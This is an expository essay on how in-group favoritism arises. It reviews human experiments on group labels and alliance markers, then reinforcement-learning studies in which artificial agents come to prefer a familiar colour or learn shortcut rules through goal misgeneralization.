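The simulation shows that "us and them" can come from a history of conduct alone, since its agents have no labels. It does not explain why the Bristol boys discriminated, because they had no history in their groups, only labels. Gray and colleagues also wrote the two rules into the program, so the agents did not have to learn them. If groups regularly form through conduct, anyone who could recognize them from the outside would have an advantage, so it would help to notice a visible marker that happened to go with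 membership.

Markers can also support cooperation directly. In *The evolution of ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod simulated the evolution of agents with group tags. Favoring agents with the same tag became widespread under many conditions, and it sustained high levels of cooperation even when the agents played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted only one move.

### Shirt colors as signs of alliance

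Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, argued that humans evolved a mental system for tracking alliances. Our ancestors lived in bands that often fought, and coalitions shifted within each band. Acts that reveal someone's loyalty, such as taking sides in a fight, are rare. The system should therefore use these acts to learn which cues that can be observed more often, such as dress or dialect, predict alliances. It should also stop using a cue that no longer predicts them.

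Earlier studies had consistently found that people automatically sort others by race, sex and age. Kurzban and colleagues doubted that humans had evolved to notice race, because ancestral hunter-gatherers traveled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a distant population. They proposed that people notice race because, in societies such as the United States, it helps predict who sides with whom. They therefore predicted that people would sort others by race less when it no longer matched the alliances in front of them.

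To test this, they showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each team had two black and two white players. The students saw 24 sentences from a heated argument between the teams, each shown for 8.5 seconds with a photograph of its speaker. After a one-minute distraction, the students unexpectedly had to match each sentence to its speaker, and they made many mistakes. People tend to confuse speakers they have mentally grouped together, so the mistakes could show whether the students had sorted the players by team or by race.

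The students saw the teams for less than four minutes. When all the men wore the same color, the students could work out the teams only from what the men said. Sorting by team had an effect size of 0.31 and sorting by race 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1. When one team wore gray and the other yellow, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. In a repeat with new photographs, the team colors reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not significantly different from zero.

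Kurzban and colleagues tested whether the bright shirts had distracted the students from everything else by repeating the experiment with teams of men and women in place of black and white men. The students sorted by team just as strongly as before, and sorting by sex fell only from 0.91 to 0.84, so they evidently had enough attention for both.

Attempts to repeat the experiment produced smaller effects. *Can race really be erased?* (Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel, 2014) reports that Johnson and Cesario found a drop in sorting by race that was too small to be statistically significant. Voorspoels and colleagues then tested 463 people online, after publicly registering their plan. Sorting by race fell when the teams had different shirts, but the effect size was 0.09, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. The effect sizes in the original experiments were 0.18 and 0.28.

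Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out a more basic problem that had gone unnoticed for almost 20 years. Both of the original conditions had racially mixed teams, which students could identify from the argument, and the conditions differed only in the color of the shirts. Testing whether mixed alliances weaken sorting by race requires comparing them with a situation that has no alliances. He added that the original study had used a faulty correction for chance errors, which biased its effect sizes.

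Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. In some conditions, people's shirt colors and hostile remarks showed that they belonged to teams. In the baseline condition, the same people wore the same two shirt colors and made hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams.

| Condition | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
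| Soccer teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, shirts still visible during the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Sorting by race fell in every team condition, and it fell more than sorting by sex did. The bottom row probably exaggerates the effect, because students who could still see the shirts could match hostile sentences to a team without remembering the speaker. Pietraszewski included this condition to measure that problem. The middle rows avoid this problem and still show a substantial drop.

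In the baseline condition, students who saw two shirt colors but no teams did not appreciably sort people by shirt. Shirt color mattered only when it marked sides. The sides don't have to be enemies or wear different colors. In Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, evidence of peaceful cooperation was enough to make people sort by alliance and to reduce sorting by race, with no effect on sorting by sex.

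These experiments are good evidence that people notice markers of alliances. They are less direct evidence about favoritism, because the students were watching other people's teams and had nothing to hand out. Explaining the Bristol results also requires assuming that being told "you are in the Klee group" sounds enough like joining an alliance to make people act as allies. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

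### Familiarity and false patterns

People may favor their group just because it is familiar, without any psychological process specific to groups. People tend to like things they have come across before, and a group's name becomes more familiar once they belong to it. Otten reports that, of the four procedures Pinter and Greenwald compared, memorizing the names of a group's members without joining it produced the strongest preference on a test that times how quickly people associate each group with good or bad words.

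Familiarity may not be the only reason. Pinter and Greenwald thought that studying the names had linked the group to participants' positive view of themselves, in which case the favoritism would still depend on how people see themselves. Familiarity alone should have an effect whether or not people feel connected to the group, so experiments would have to vary familiarity and connection separately. Pietraszewski's baseline shows that people don't organize their memories by a color just because they can see it, but his students wore neither color, so it can't show whether they would have preferred a color of their own.

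Another general tendency is illusory correlation, in which people see a connection between two unrelated things. In a 1976 experiment, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read 26 statements about members of Group A and 13 about members of Group B. Both groups had nine good acts for every four bad ones. Readers still overestimated how many of the bad acts came from Group B, and liked that group less. A common explanation is that bad acts and Group B were both relatively rare, so the combination stood out in memory.

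The same mistake could turn people against an out-group that they meet less often than their own. But it explains the classic minimal group result poorly, because the Bristol boys received no reports of what either group had done and so had no examples to misremember. Illusory correlation is more likely to strengthen a bias after groups have begun to interact than to start one.

A third possibility is that people find out-group members harder to tell apart. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, a simulation from 2019, gave this tendency to agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that confuses out-group members with one another can't learn which of them cooperate, or repay those that do. It can do both within its own group, so cooperation develops more easily there. The groups are arbitrary, and no agent begins with a preference for its own. But like illusory correlation,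 this mechanism needs repeated encounters, which minimal groups don't have.

The learning explanation best fits the original experiments if it relies on what people learned before they arrived. Someone who has spent years in families, classes and teams has often found that members of her own group help her more than outsiders do. When she hears the word "group", she may expect the same in a new case without thinking. The reciprocity that Yamagishi describes would then be a learned habit, and people with a different history, or with none, would behave differently.

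### Doing what the experimenter expects

A participant who learns almost nothing about the recipients except their groups may reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants her to use that information. She might then favor her own side to cooperate with the experimenter, or because people on teams are supposed to. Tajfel and Turner answered that few participants had guessed the hypothesis, but people can follow a hint without being able to state the theory behind it.

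A wish to please doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears in measures that people can't easily control. Otten cites experiments in which people who had just joined a group associated it with good things more quickly than they did the out-group. In Ratner and Amodio's work, recordings of brain activity and response times indicated that people processed the faces of supposed in-group members faster. Greenaway and colleagues asked participants to build an object from written instructions. The results were better when the instructions supposedly came from an in-group member, and the gap narrowed when the researchers introduced a larger group that included both sides. A wish to please seems unlikely to make someone follow one set of instructions less well.

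The experiments on common knowledge also count against the idea. In both conditions, participants learned their partner's group from the experimenter, so they should have felt much the same pressure to use it. But they favored their own group only when their partner also knew which group they were in. A critic could say that telling participants what their partner knows is itself a hint, but the hint would have to be about reputation, which is what Yamagishi's theory concerns.

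Expectations may still influence the amounts people hand out. A person can feel immediate warmth toward her group and then give it two extra points partly because the task seems to call for it. The automatic responses are evidence that the preference is real, but they don't show how much of the gap in points comes from it.

### What adults bring to the laboratory

These explanations overlap more than the debate over them suggests. People might have evolved to notice alliances, learned from experience that allies return favors, and enjoy belonging to the side that comes out ahead. In strictly minimal groups, the evidence that favoritism depends on expected reciprocity and reputation seems stronger than the evidence that it serves self-esteem. The research on alliances is the most informative about how a meaningless color becomes a sign of group membership.

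The hardest question is whether the tendency is built in or learned. Studies of adults can't settle it, because even if the experimenter has just invented the Klee group, the participants have all belonged to other groups before. Kurzban and colleagues stressed that their students had spent a lifetime learning to use race as a guide to social alliances, yet a few minutes of contrary evidence weakened its effect. An evolved system for tracking alliances could update that fast, but so could a general ability to learn which signs are useful, in people who had already learned that teams matter.

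Differences between countries also don't show whether the bias is learned or built in. Americans' stronger favoritism than that of Japanese participants may reflect different experiences of groups, but a built-in tendency might also respond to local conditions. Children have less experience, but even a three-year-old has spent her life depending on some people more than others. To test whether learning alone can produce the bias, researchers need a learner whose entire experience they control, which is one reason to study artificial agents that start with random weights.

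## Do agents that start with no bias come to prefer their own color?

Agents that start with no bias come to prefer their own color if most of their rewarding encounters have been with that color. Köster and colleagues trained red and blue agents whose networks began with random weights, in a game where a partner's color made no difference to the reward. The agents came to approach partners of their own color. Those that never met the other color kept this preference, while those that did gradually lost it.

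The approach follows *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which suggested letting an agent's ideas about groups form through deep reinforcement learning, with as little hand-engineering as possible. This keeps designers from building in the bias they want to explain.

### The game and the two servers

Each training run has 16 agents, eight red and eight blue, each with its own network. Eight agents play at a time on a flat map scattered with red, green and blue resources. An agent that walks over a resource adds it to its inventory and gains a transparent headband, which signals that it is ready to interact. Another agent can then hit it with a short-range beam, after which both agents freeze for 16 frames, vanish for 50 and reappear at one of the starting points. An episode lasts between 1,000 and 5,000 time steps, so the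 same two agents may meet repeatedly.

The reward for an encounter is proportional to the dot product of the two agents' inventories, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, an agent with only four red resources, (4, 0, 0), gets a product of 12 when it meets an agent with (3, 0, 0) and zero when it meets one with (0, 3, 0). Agents therefore do best by collecting a lot of one resource and finding a partner that has collected the same one.

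The researchers controlled whom the agents met by running two copies of the game, which they call servers. On the in-group server, all eight players have the same color. On the mixed server, players are drawn from the two groups in a ratio that stays fixed for the whole run. That ratio can be anywhere from 8:0 to 4:4, with either color in the majority. In the default 6:2 setting, an agent plays about half of its episodes on each server.

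Because of the in-group server, agents have more contact with their own color even at a 4:4 ratio. The table gives the share of other players in an agent's games who have the other color, assuming that agents divide their time equally between the servers at every ratio. At 6:2, for instance, each of the six majority players on the mixed server sees two players of the other color among the seven others, while each of the two minority players sees six. The average share is 43% on the mixed server and about 21% across both servers.

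| Ratio on the mixed server | Out-group share on the mixed server | Out-group share over both servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7:1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 6:2 | 43% | 21% |
| 5:3 | 54% | 27% |
| 4:4 | 57% | 29% |

### A choice between a red and a blue partner

In five training runs at 6:2, agents interacted with their own color more often than the researchers expected from random encounters. Even when a game had only two players of one color, they sought each other out.

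However, these counts are hard to interpret. One agent's beam is enough for an encounter, so a red agent's record partly reflects which players came to it. The baseline for random encounters is also odd. At 6:2, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are mixed (43%), but the published formula gives an expected share of 12 out of 44 (27%). If the researchers counted each encounter once, this baseline would make the bias look smaller than it was.

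A separate test avoids both problems. Köster and colleagues periodically copied an agent during training, froze the copy's weights so that it could not learn, and put it in a small arena with some resources and two motionless players, one red and one blue. Both players wore headbands and were placed at random. The trial ended when the copy interacted with one of them, or after 1,000 steps. The researchers tested six agents of each color, with about 50 trials for every 30 million steps of training. Their bias score ranges from 0 (no preference) to 0.5 (the agent always picks its own color).

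Neither of the two players does anything, so they differ only in color. A consistent preference for one of them must therefore be based on color.

Both groups preferred their own color. The bias was largest when the groups never met, and smaller the more contact they had. In every setting with some contact, it also declined as training went on. Köster and colleagues also report that the agents took longer to unlearn the bias than to acquire it.

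The F values are very large, at 4,262 for the overall bias and 600 for the effect of contact. An F value compares the size of an effect with the variation among individual agents, and doesn't measure how strong the preference is. These values probably overstate how certain the results are, because the analysis treats 60 agents as separate data points when they come from only five training runs, one for each ratio. Agents that train together shape each other's experience, so a quirk of one run could affect all 12 agents tested from it. The researchers repeated the 6:2 setting four more times, so that result is better supported than the exact differences between ratios.

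### How equal rewards can produce unequal preferences

A small calculation shows how a preference could appear and then fade although both colors are equally rewarding. It is an illustration, not the model that Köster and colleagues used. Suppose an agent keeps one number for each color, V, its estimate of what an encounter with that color is worth. Both estimates start at 0, and every encounter actually pays 1. After each encounter, the agent moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward:

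V ← V + 0.1 × (1 − V)

After n encounters with members of a group, an agent values that group at V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. An agent that has met 14 in-group members and 2 out-group members, the same proportion as in the 7:1 setting, values the in-group at 0.77 and the out-group at 0.19. After ten times as many encounters with each, the values are about 1.00 and 0.88.

| In-group encounters | Out-group encounters | In-group value | Out-group value | Gap |
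|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 70 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 140 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 160 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The gap peaks after about 24 encounters but doesn't fall to half its peak until about 90. The agent learns its own group's value quickly but the other group's slowly, because only one encounter in eight is with the other group. This could be why the agents in the study unlearned their bias more slowly than they acquired it. If the groups never meet, as in the last row, the value the agent assigns to the out-group stays at zero and the gap never closes.

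In this calculation, the agent comes to prefer the familiar color only if encounters turn out better than it first expected. If every encounter gave a reward of −1, the estimates would be −0.77 after 14 encounters and −0.19 after 2, so the agent would prefer the color it had met less often. It would also prefer that color if its initial estimates were too high. With both estimates starting at 2 and a true reward of 1, they would fall to 1.23 for the familiar color and 1.81 for the unfamiliar one. Every encounter in Köster and colleagues' game gave the agents something to gain, so their experiments don't show how unpleasant encounters would affect preferences.

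The calculation also fixes the number of encounters in advance. In the game, an agent that prefers red will meet more red players and learn even more about red, which should slow its learning about blue. Köster and colleagues point out that their agents could never permanently avoid the other group, which made it easier for the bias to disappear. Agents that could choose whom to interact with might keep the bias much longer.

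### Similar colors, walls and cells

The two estimates in the calculation are separate, but a neural network can carry over what it learns about one color to a similar one. Köster and colleagues repeated the experiment at all five ratios with two pairs of purples. In RGB values, the original red and blue are about 212 units apart, while the purples are about 141 units apart in one pair and 71 in the other. The closer the colors were, the smaller the bias. An agent that has learned to approach a reddish purple player will also tend to approach a bluish purple one, because the two players produce similar inputs.

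Köster and colleagues then tested whether seeing the other group was enough for agents to lose their bias. They changed the map by putting a wall between red and blue players, who could see each other across it but not interact. The bias remained very high at all five ratios. The researchers conclude that an agent needs rewarding encounters with the other group to lose its bias.

The wall may do more than withhold experience, though. A red agent on the mixed server sees blue players whom it can never reach. Moving toward them earns it nothing, while moving toward a red player often pays. In that setting, color does predict whether an approach will succeed, so an agent could learn that blue players are a waste of time. The result still shows that sight alone doesn't remove the bias, but it can't distinguish an agent that has learned nothing about blue players from one that has learned to ignore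 them. (What agents learn from markers that do predict rewards is the subject of the next section.)

A third map had the opposite effect. It had eight cells. Seven had one starting point for a red player and one for a blue player, and the eighth had room for two players of each color. Most agents were therefore either alone or with a partner of the other color. The bias vanished, except at 8:0, where the groups still never met.

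If only the number of encounters mattered, agents that mostly meet the other color should come to prefer it, at least early on, just as the agents in the main experiment preferred their own. Köster and colleagues report only that the bias was absent. Perhaps the agents learned both values so thoroughly that no gap remained, or an early preference for the other color was too brief to matter. Or something besides the number of encounters may pull agents toward their own color and have offset the effect.

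Another possible explanation for the main result is that groups that spend most of their time apart develop different habits. For example, red agents might collect green resources while blue agents collect red ones. A red agent would then earn more from other red agents and would have good reason to prefer them. Köster and colleagues therefore repeated all five ratios with only one kind of resource in each episode, so that the groups could not develop different conventions. They conclude that a difference in experience is enough to produce the bias.

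### Telling individuals apart by one pixel

In the main experiment, all players of one color look the same. In another test, which used the 7:1 setting, Köster and colleagues gave each agent a distinctive pixel on its sprite. They also made one agent in each group a worse partner. Agents that interacted with it froze for longer than usual, which left them less time to earn rewards. The length of this delay varied from run to run.

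The researchers then gave frozen copies of the agents a choice between the bad partner and a plain sprite of the same color. Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the delay was very long, and in neither group when it was short. With delays in between, they were better at avoiding the bad partner in their own group than the one in the other group, which they had met less often. When the pixel was darker, and so harder to notice, agents needed a longer delay to learn to the same degree.

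A whole group can be worth less to an agent that can't recognize its one bad member. Suppose there are eight red and eight blue players, with one bad partner in each group. An encounter with a good partner is worth 1 and an encounter with a bad one 0.2. An agent that can tell the reds apart will choose a good one and earn 1. If it can't tell the blues apart, it will earn 0.9 on average by choosing one at random. It therefore has a reason to prefer reds, although the two groups are equally good.

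The runs fit this account, but loosely. Köster and colleagues measured how much better the agents were at recognizing the bad partner in their own group than in the other, and compared this with their overall bias. The correlation was 0.63 over 13 runs with the bright pixel and 0.58 over 13 runs with the dark pixel, corresponding to about 40% and 34% of the variation in bias. With so few runs, the correlations are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 0.12 to 0.88 and 0.04 to 0.86.

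The correlation also doesn't show that poor recognition caused the bias. In some runs, the two groups may have met less often, which would make the agents both more biased and worse at telling out-group members apart. The varying delays could have affected both measures too. A better test would make out-group members easier to tell apart while keeping the amount of contact constant.

*Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* provides some support for a causal link. Making agents see outsiders as alike was enough to produce favoritism, though greater benefits from cooperation could weaken that favoritism. Köster and colleagues did not program their agents to confuse individuals with one another, so their experiment adds a possible source of the confusion, which is a shortage of experience.

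### Fair agents in biased company

Köster and colleagues also tested agents that had had equal contact with both groups. They trained these agents only on a 4:4 server, without an in-group server. They then turned learning off and put two reds and two blues from this population into the full game with two reds and two blues from the biased 6:2 population. In these games, the agents from the 4:4 server had more encounters with their own color.

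Fair agents can have in-group encounters without preferring their own color. A biased red agent looking for a red partner may find a fair red agent and use its beam to start an encounter. This counts as an in-group encounter for the fair agent too, even though it would have been just as ready to meet a blue player. An observer who knew only which agents had met could easily conclude that all of them were biased.

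Köster and colleagues take the result as evidence that the surrounding population can keep groups apart even when some individuals have no bias. Since the agents weren't learning, the test can't show whether the fair ones would have become biased in time. The toy calculation suggests that they might not, because an agent with long experience of both colors already values each at nearly 1, so more encounters with one of them would change little. A newcomer would be more likely to become biased, because it would start with both values at 0 and learn mostly about the color that approached it.

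### What the agents do not give up

Choosing between a red and a blue partner is a much weaker test of favoritism than the payoff matrices Tajfel gave schoolboys. The agents only choose whom to approach, and they give up nothing by picking their own color. Tajfel's boys divided money between others, and a boy in the Kandinsky group could put his group ahead only by giving it less money than he could have.

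Like giving a child a single sticker to hand out, the probe shows which group an agent favors but not how strongly. An agent that values red at 1.00 and blue at 0.99 may choose red every time and get the highest possible bias score, yet it might switch if the blue player offered a slightly better reward. Researchers could measure the strength of the preference by increasing the reward for choosing the out-group partner until the agent switched, but the published probes don't include this test.

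The groups are also not minimal in the strict sense, because a red agent has met red players many times before anyone tests it. Köster and colleagues show how a first preference might develop in a learner with no social instincts, but not how that learner would come to favor a newly invented group.

### My color, or the color I grew up with?

Köster and colleagues describe their agents as preferring players who look like themselves. But almost every red agent in the study trained mainly with other red agents, so it might have learned to approach red players regardless of its own color.

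An agent could in principle look for partners of its own color. It can probably see its own color, because its view includes the square where it stands, along with five squares to each side, nine ahead and one behind. The additional experiments don't settle whether agents choose partners this way. They cover a single resource, repeated 6:2 runs, larger vision networks and a mix of fair and biased agents, but none of them trains a red agent mainly among blue agents and then gives it a choice of partners.

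The cells come closest to separating familiarity from shared color, because agents there met the other color more often than their own. The bias disappeared, which suggests that sharing a color isn't enough to produce a lasting preference. A red agent that preferred blue would be stronger evidence that familiarity explains the whole bias.

Biologists have run the missing experiment on real fish. In *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (University of Texas at Austin, 2004), Raymond Engeszer, Michael Ryan and David Parichy used ordinary striped zebrafish and a mutant strain without stripes. They separated the young by type, then put about 40 of each type in separate tanks, each fish with three companions that had either its own pattern or the other one. A few months later, they moved each fish to the middle of a tank with four striped fish at one end and four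 unstriped fish at the other. Plastic dividers blocked chemical and sound cues, so the fish had to choose by sight.

The fish preferred the pattern they had grown up with, regardless of their own pattern. Striped fish raised with unstriped fish sought out unstriped fish, and vice versa. According to *Social Preference Tests in Zebrafish*, a 2021 review, fish that grew up alone had no preference for either pattern. The university mentions fish that spent 595 of 600 seconds with one group, but those were extreme cases. The average was about 372 seconds, or 62% of the time.

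A zebrafish's preference for a pattern therefore depends on the fish it lives with early in life, not on its own pattern. Simulated agents may learn differently, but this is a reason to suspect that Köster and colleagues' red agents prefer red because it is familiar.

### Artificial fish

*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) adapts the zebrafish experiment to simulated fish. The researchers raised four orange fish together in one virtual tank and four blue fish in another. Each fish had its own neural network with random starting weights and saw through a 64-by-64-pixel camera on its head.

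These fish are rewarded only for curiosity, not for meeting each other. The reward depends on a second network that makes predictions. In one version, this network predicts what the fish will see after its next movement, and the prediction is compared with what the camera records. The larger the error, the larger the reward. The tank's white walls soon become easy to predict, but other fish keep moving in unexpected ways. A fish therefore gets more reward when it keeps other fish in view, and it gradually learns to follow them.

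*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023), an earlier conference paper, explains why a curious fish chooses the familiar color over one it has never seen. The researchers slow down learning during training and stop it before the test. After that, the fish gets no reward for surprise and repeats the movements that used to earn it, which it learned in response to fish of one color. If learning continued, the fish would keep looking for unpredictable things and probably wouldn't stay with fish of the familiar color.

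For the test, the researchers placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. The fish in the shoals stayed in formation and made identical swimming motions, so their behavior gave no reason to prefer either side. Each test fish had 1,000 trials. In the 2023 experiment, the eight fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time with the familiar color. Five of them spent more than 90% there, while the other three spent between 55% and 63%. (These individual figures allow an average of only about 85% at most, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off.)

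The fish differed this much despite having the same design and upbringing apart from color. Their random starting weights and individual encounters in the tank were apparently enough to make some strongly prefer the familiar color and leave others nearly indifferent. With only eight fish from two tanks, the average is a rough guide to what another set would do.

In the 2024 experiments, McGraw and colleagues found a preference for the familiar color with all four types of curiosity reward they tried. When they released all eight fish into one tank, the fish stayed closer to others of their own color. Fish that had trained alone showed little or no preference, like the isolated zebrafish. So the tendency to join a group of one's own color developed only through experience with other fish. Reducing the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its normal strength also weakened the preference.

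Most artificial fish were much more attached to the familiar color than real zebrafish are. McGraw and colleagues suspect this is because curiosity was the artificial fish's only motive. Real fish also have hunger and other needs, which may draw them away from their companions.

The researchers did not reproduce the most informative part of the zebrafish study, in which some fish grew up with the other type. Their orange fish had only orange companions, so their design has the same gap as Köster and colleagues'. The camera partly closes this gap, because it faces forward from the fish's head and nothing else in the input gives the fish's color. Unless its own body comes into view, an orange fish cannot find out that it is orange, so it can learn to approach orange but not to approach fish that match itself.

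An earlier experiment supports the same reading. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, used the same kind of curiosity reward in virtual animals modeled on newborn birds. They raised each agent alone with a single moving object, then let it choose between that object and one with a different color or shape. The agents spent more time with the familiar object, whichever one it was. A general preference for one color, including the agent's own, can't explain this result in every case. The objects weren't groupmates, though, so the experiment resembles a duckling attaching itself to the first thing it sees more than a choice between two teams.

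In Köster and colleagues' color game, the preference faded because the agents kept learning and kept meeting the other group, but in real zebrafish it seems to last. According to the review article *Mind the fish*, changing a fish's companions does not reverse the preference once it has formed. The toy calculation can produce either outcome. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, the gap closes as the encounters add up. If the rate drops to zero after 14 encounters with one color and 2 with the other, the gap stays at 0.58, however many friendly agents the agent meets afterward.

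## What do agents learn when the marker predicts behavior?

Agents trained where color predicts behavior usually learn to judge partners by color, and they tend to keep doing so after color stops predicting anything. In a match between two teams, color greatly affects the reward because teammates help and opponents get in the way, whereas a partner's color had no effect on the reward in Köster and colleagues' game.

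### Two rules with the same reward

In the ball game described earlier, the shirt rule and the conduct rule earned the same reward throughout training. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns only from observations, actions and rewards, so nothing in its data favors one rule over the other. More training of the same kind or a more accurate reward wouldn't help, because training never includes a game that could distinguish the two rules.

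Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the goal designers intend with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same actions. A training level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Such a level can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A match in which all reds help and no blues do is non-distinguishing, with "help reds" as the proxy for "help those who help".

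A few exceptions may not stop an agent from learning to go by color. Suppose each game is worth between 0 and 1 point, and one game in a hundred includes a helpful blue player or a selfish red one. An agent that goes by color loses at most 0.01 points per game on average. Real training stops short of the best possible score, so it may well end with the agent still going by color. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can pursue the proxy and still count as nearly optimal if the exceptions are rare enough.

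Their theorem shows only that training may produce the shirt rule. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two rules fit the training data equally well, the result depends on which kinds of rule the network learns most easily and on chance, including its random starting weights.

### Shortcuts in games without teams

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

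Another of their experiments is closer to the case of team shirts. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Color and shape had predicted the reward equally well, but the agent had learned to rely on color. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and traced it to the color channel (red, green or blue) the agent used to detect its target. The experiment shows that a network can learn to rely on color without any reward for doing so, but because the choice of channel was arbitrary, it doesn't show that networks always prefer color to shape.

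Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many exceptions, levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, an agent needs before it stops pursuing the proxy. With ordinary training, exceptions had to make up about 10% of levels in two maze games and about 1% in a third. Agents needed fewer exceptions when the training program kept returning to levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. This method works only if exceptions occur now and then or the program can construct them.

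Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned a shortcut: following its partner, whether or not the partner's route earned reward. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and during training an expert bot showed it the correct order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though the agent's input included its past rewards.

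The most recent experiments also involve single agents rather than teams. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which don't. In one version, they put a tag resembling a web-index label on every factual question. After training, adding the tag to simple math problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so an unnecessary search didn't reduce it if the model still answered correctly.

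Yang and colleagues then varied how reliably a different cue, an instruction about the answer's format, went with the factual questions. On harder math problems, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points when the link was perfect and by about 12 points when it held 80% or 90% of the time. At 70% and below, the effect was at most about 2 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The cues had little effect when their wording suggested writing code instead of searching. Agents may therefore learn a shortcut more easily from a label whose meaning suggests the behavior than from an arbitrary one.

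### How much a color is worth

In team games, color has a further advantage over conduct, because an agent can see a partner's color as soon as it sees the partner. To judge conduct, the agent has to watch the partner for a while and remember what it did. A calculation with Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much this should matter.

Suppose 80% of the partners with an agent's own color are cooperators, compared with 40% of the others. Cooperators act generously 90% of the time and everyone else 30% of the time. If a partner of the other color acts generously once, the probability that it is a cooperator becomes

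(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

A second generous act raises it to 0.86.

| What the partner has done so far | Own color | Other color | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One generous act | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Two generous acts | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Three generous acts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| One ungenerous act | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Before a partner has done anything, color is the agent's only evidence of how the partner will behave, and ignoring it would make the agent's guesses worse. But the partner's conduct soon outweighs color. After two generous acts, a partner of the other color is more likely to be generous than a stranger of the agent's own color. A single ungenerous act is enough to make an own-color partner less likely to be generous than a stranger of the other color.

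An agent needs memory to add up the evidence in this way, and even with memory it may never get the evidence. If it deals only with partners who are at least 50% likely to cooperate, it will turn away every stranger of the other color and never see how they would have behaved. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) discusses a general version of this problem called policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits help create the correlations it relies on. For example, if an agent plays only with reds, all its rewards will come from reds.

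The calculation also shows why team training is an extreme case. If 99% of own-color partners and 1% of the others were cooperators, an agent would have to see five generous acts before a partner of the other color was more likely than not to be a cooperator. If color had always predicted behavior perfectly, the starting probability would be zero and no number of generous acts could raise it, so even an agent with an excellent memory and flawless reasoning could still mistrust a helpful blue player.

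### Choosing a partner for a boat race

In economics, statistical discrimination means judging individuals by a visible trait because it tends to go with a relevant quality that is hard to see. It doesn't require a preference for one group over another. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested whether reinforcement learning produces it.

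Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first calculated how much an agent gains by tracking how its partners behave. In their model, an agent chooses a partner in each of several rounds. It earns 3 points if both cooperate and 0 if it cooperates with a defector. Let ρ be the probability that a first partner, chosen by color, cooperates. The table gives an agent's expected total over eight rounds. The ρ = 0.5 column is their example, and the other columns apply their formulas to colors that predict behavior better.

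| How the agent chooses partners | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By color, and always cooperates | 12.0 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| By color, but leaves partners who defect | 21.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| By color once, then only partners it has seen cooperate | 22.5 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| Knows from the start who cooperates | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Remembering conduct nearly doubles the agent's earnings when color doesn't predict behavior. The benefit shrinks as color becomes more reliable. When color predicts behavior perfectly, all four policies earn 24 points, so an agent gains nothing by learning the harder ones.

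The experiment used a game in which six players pair up to row across a river and collect apples on the far side. A boat moves quickly if both rowers paddle. A player can also flail, which rarely moves the boat and makes a paddling partner lose points. Players are purple or teal, and each wears a four-pixel badge that identifies it for one episode. An agent could therefore remember who had paddled well and look for that player before the next race.

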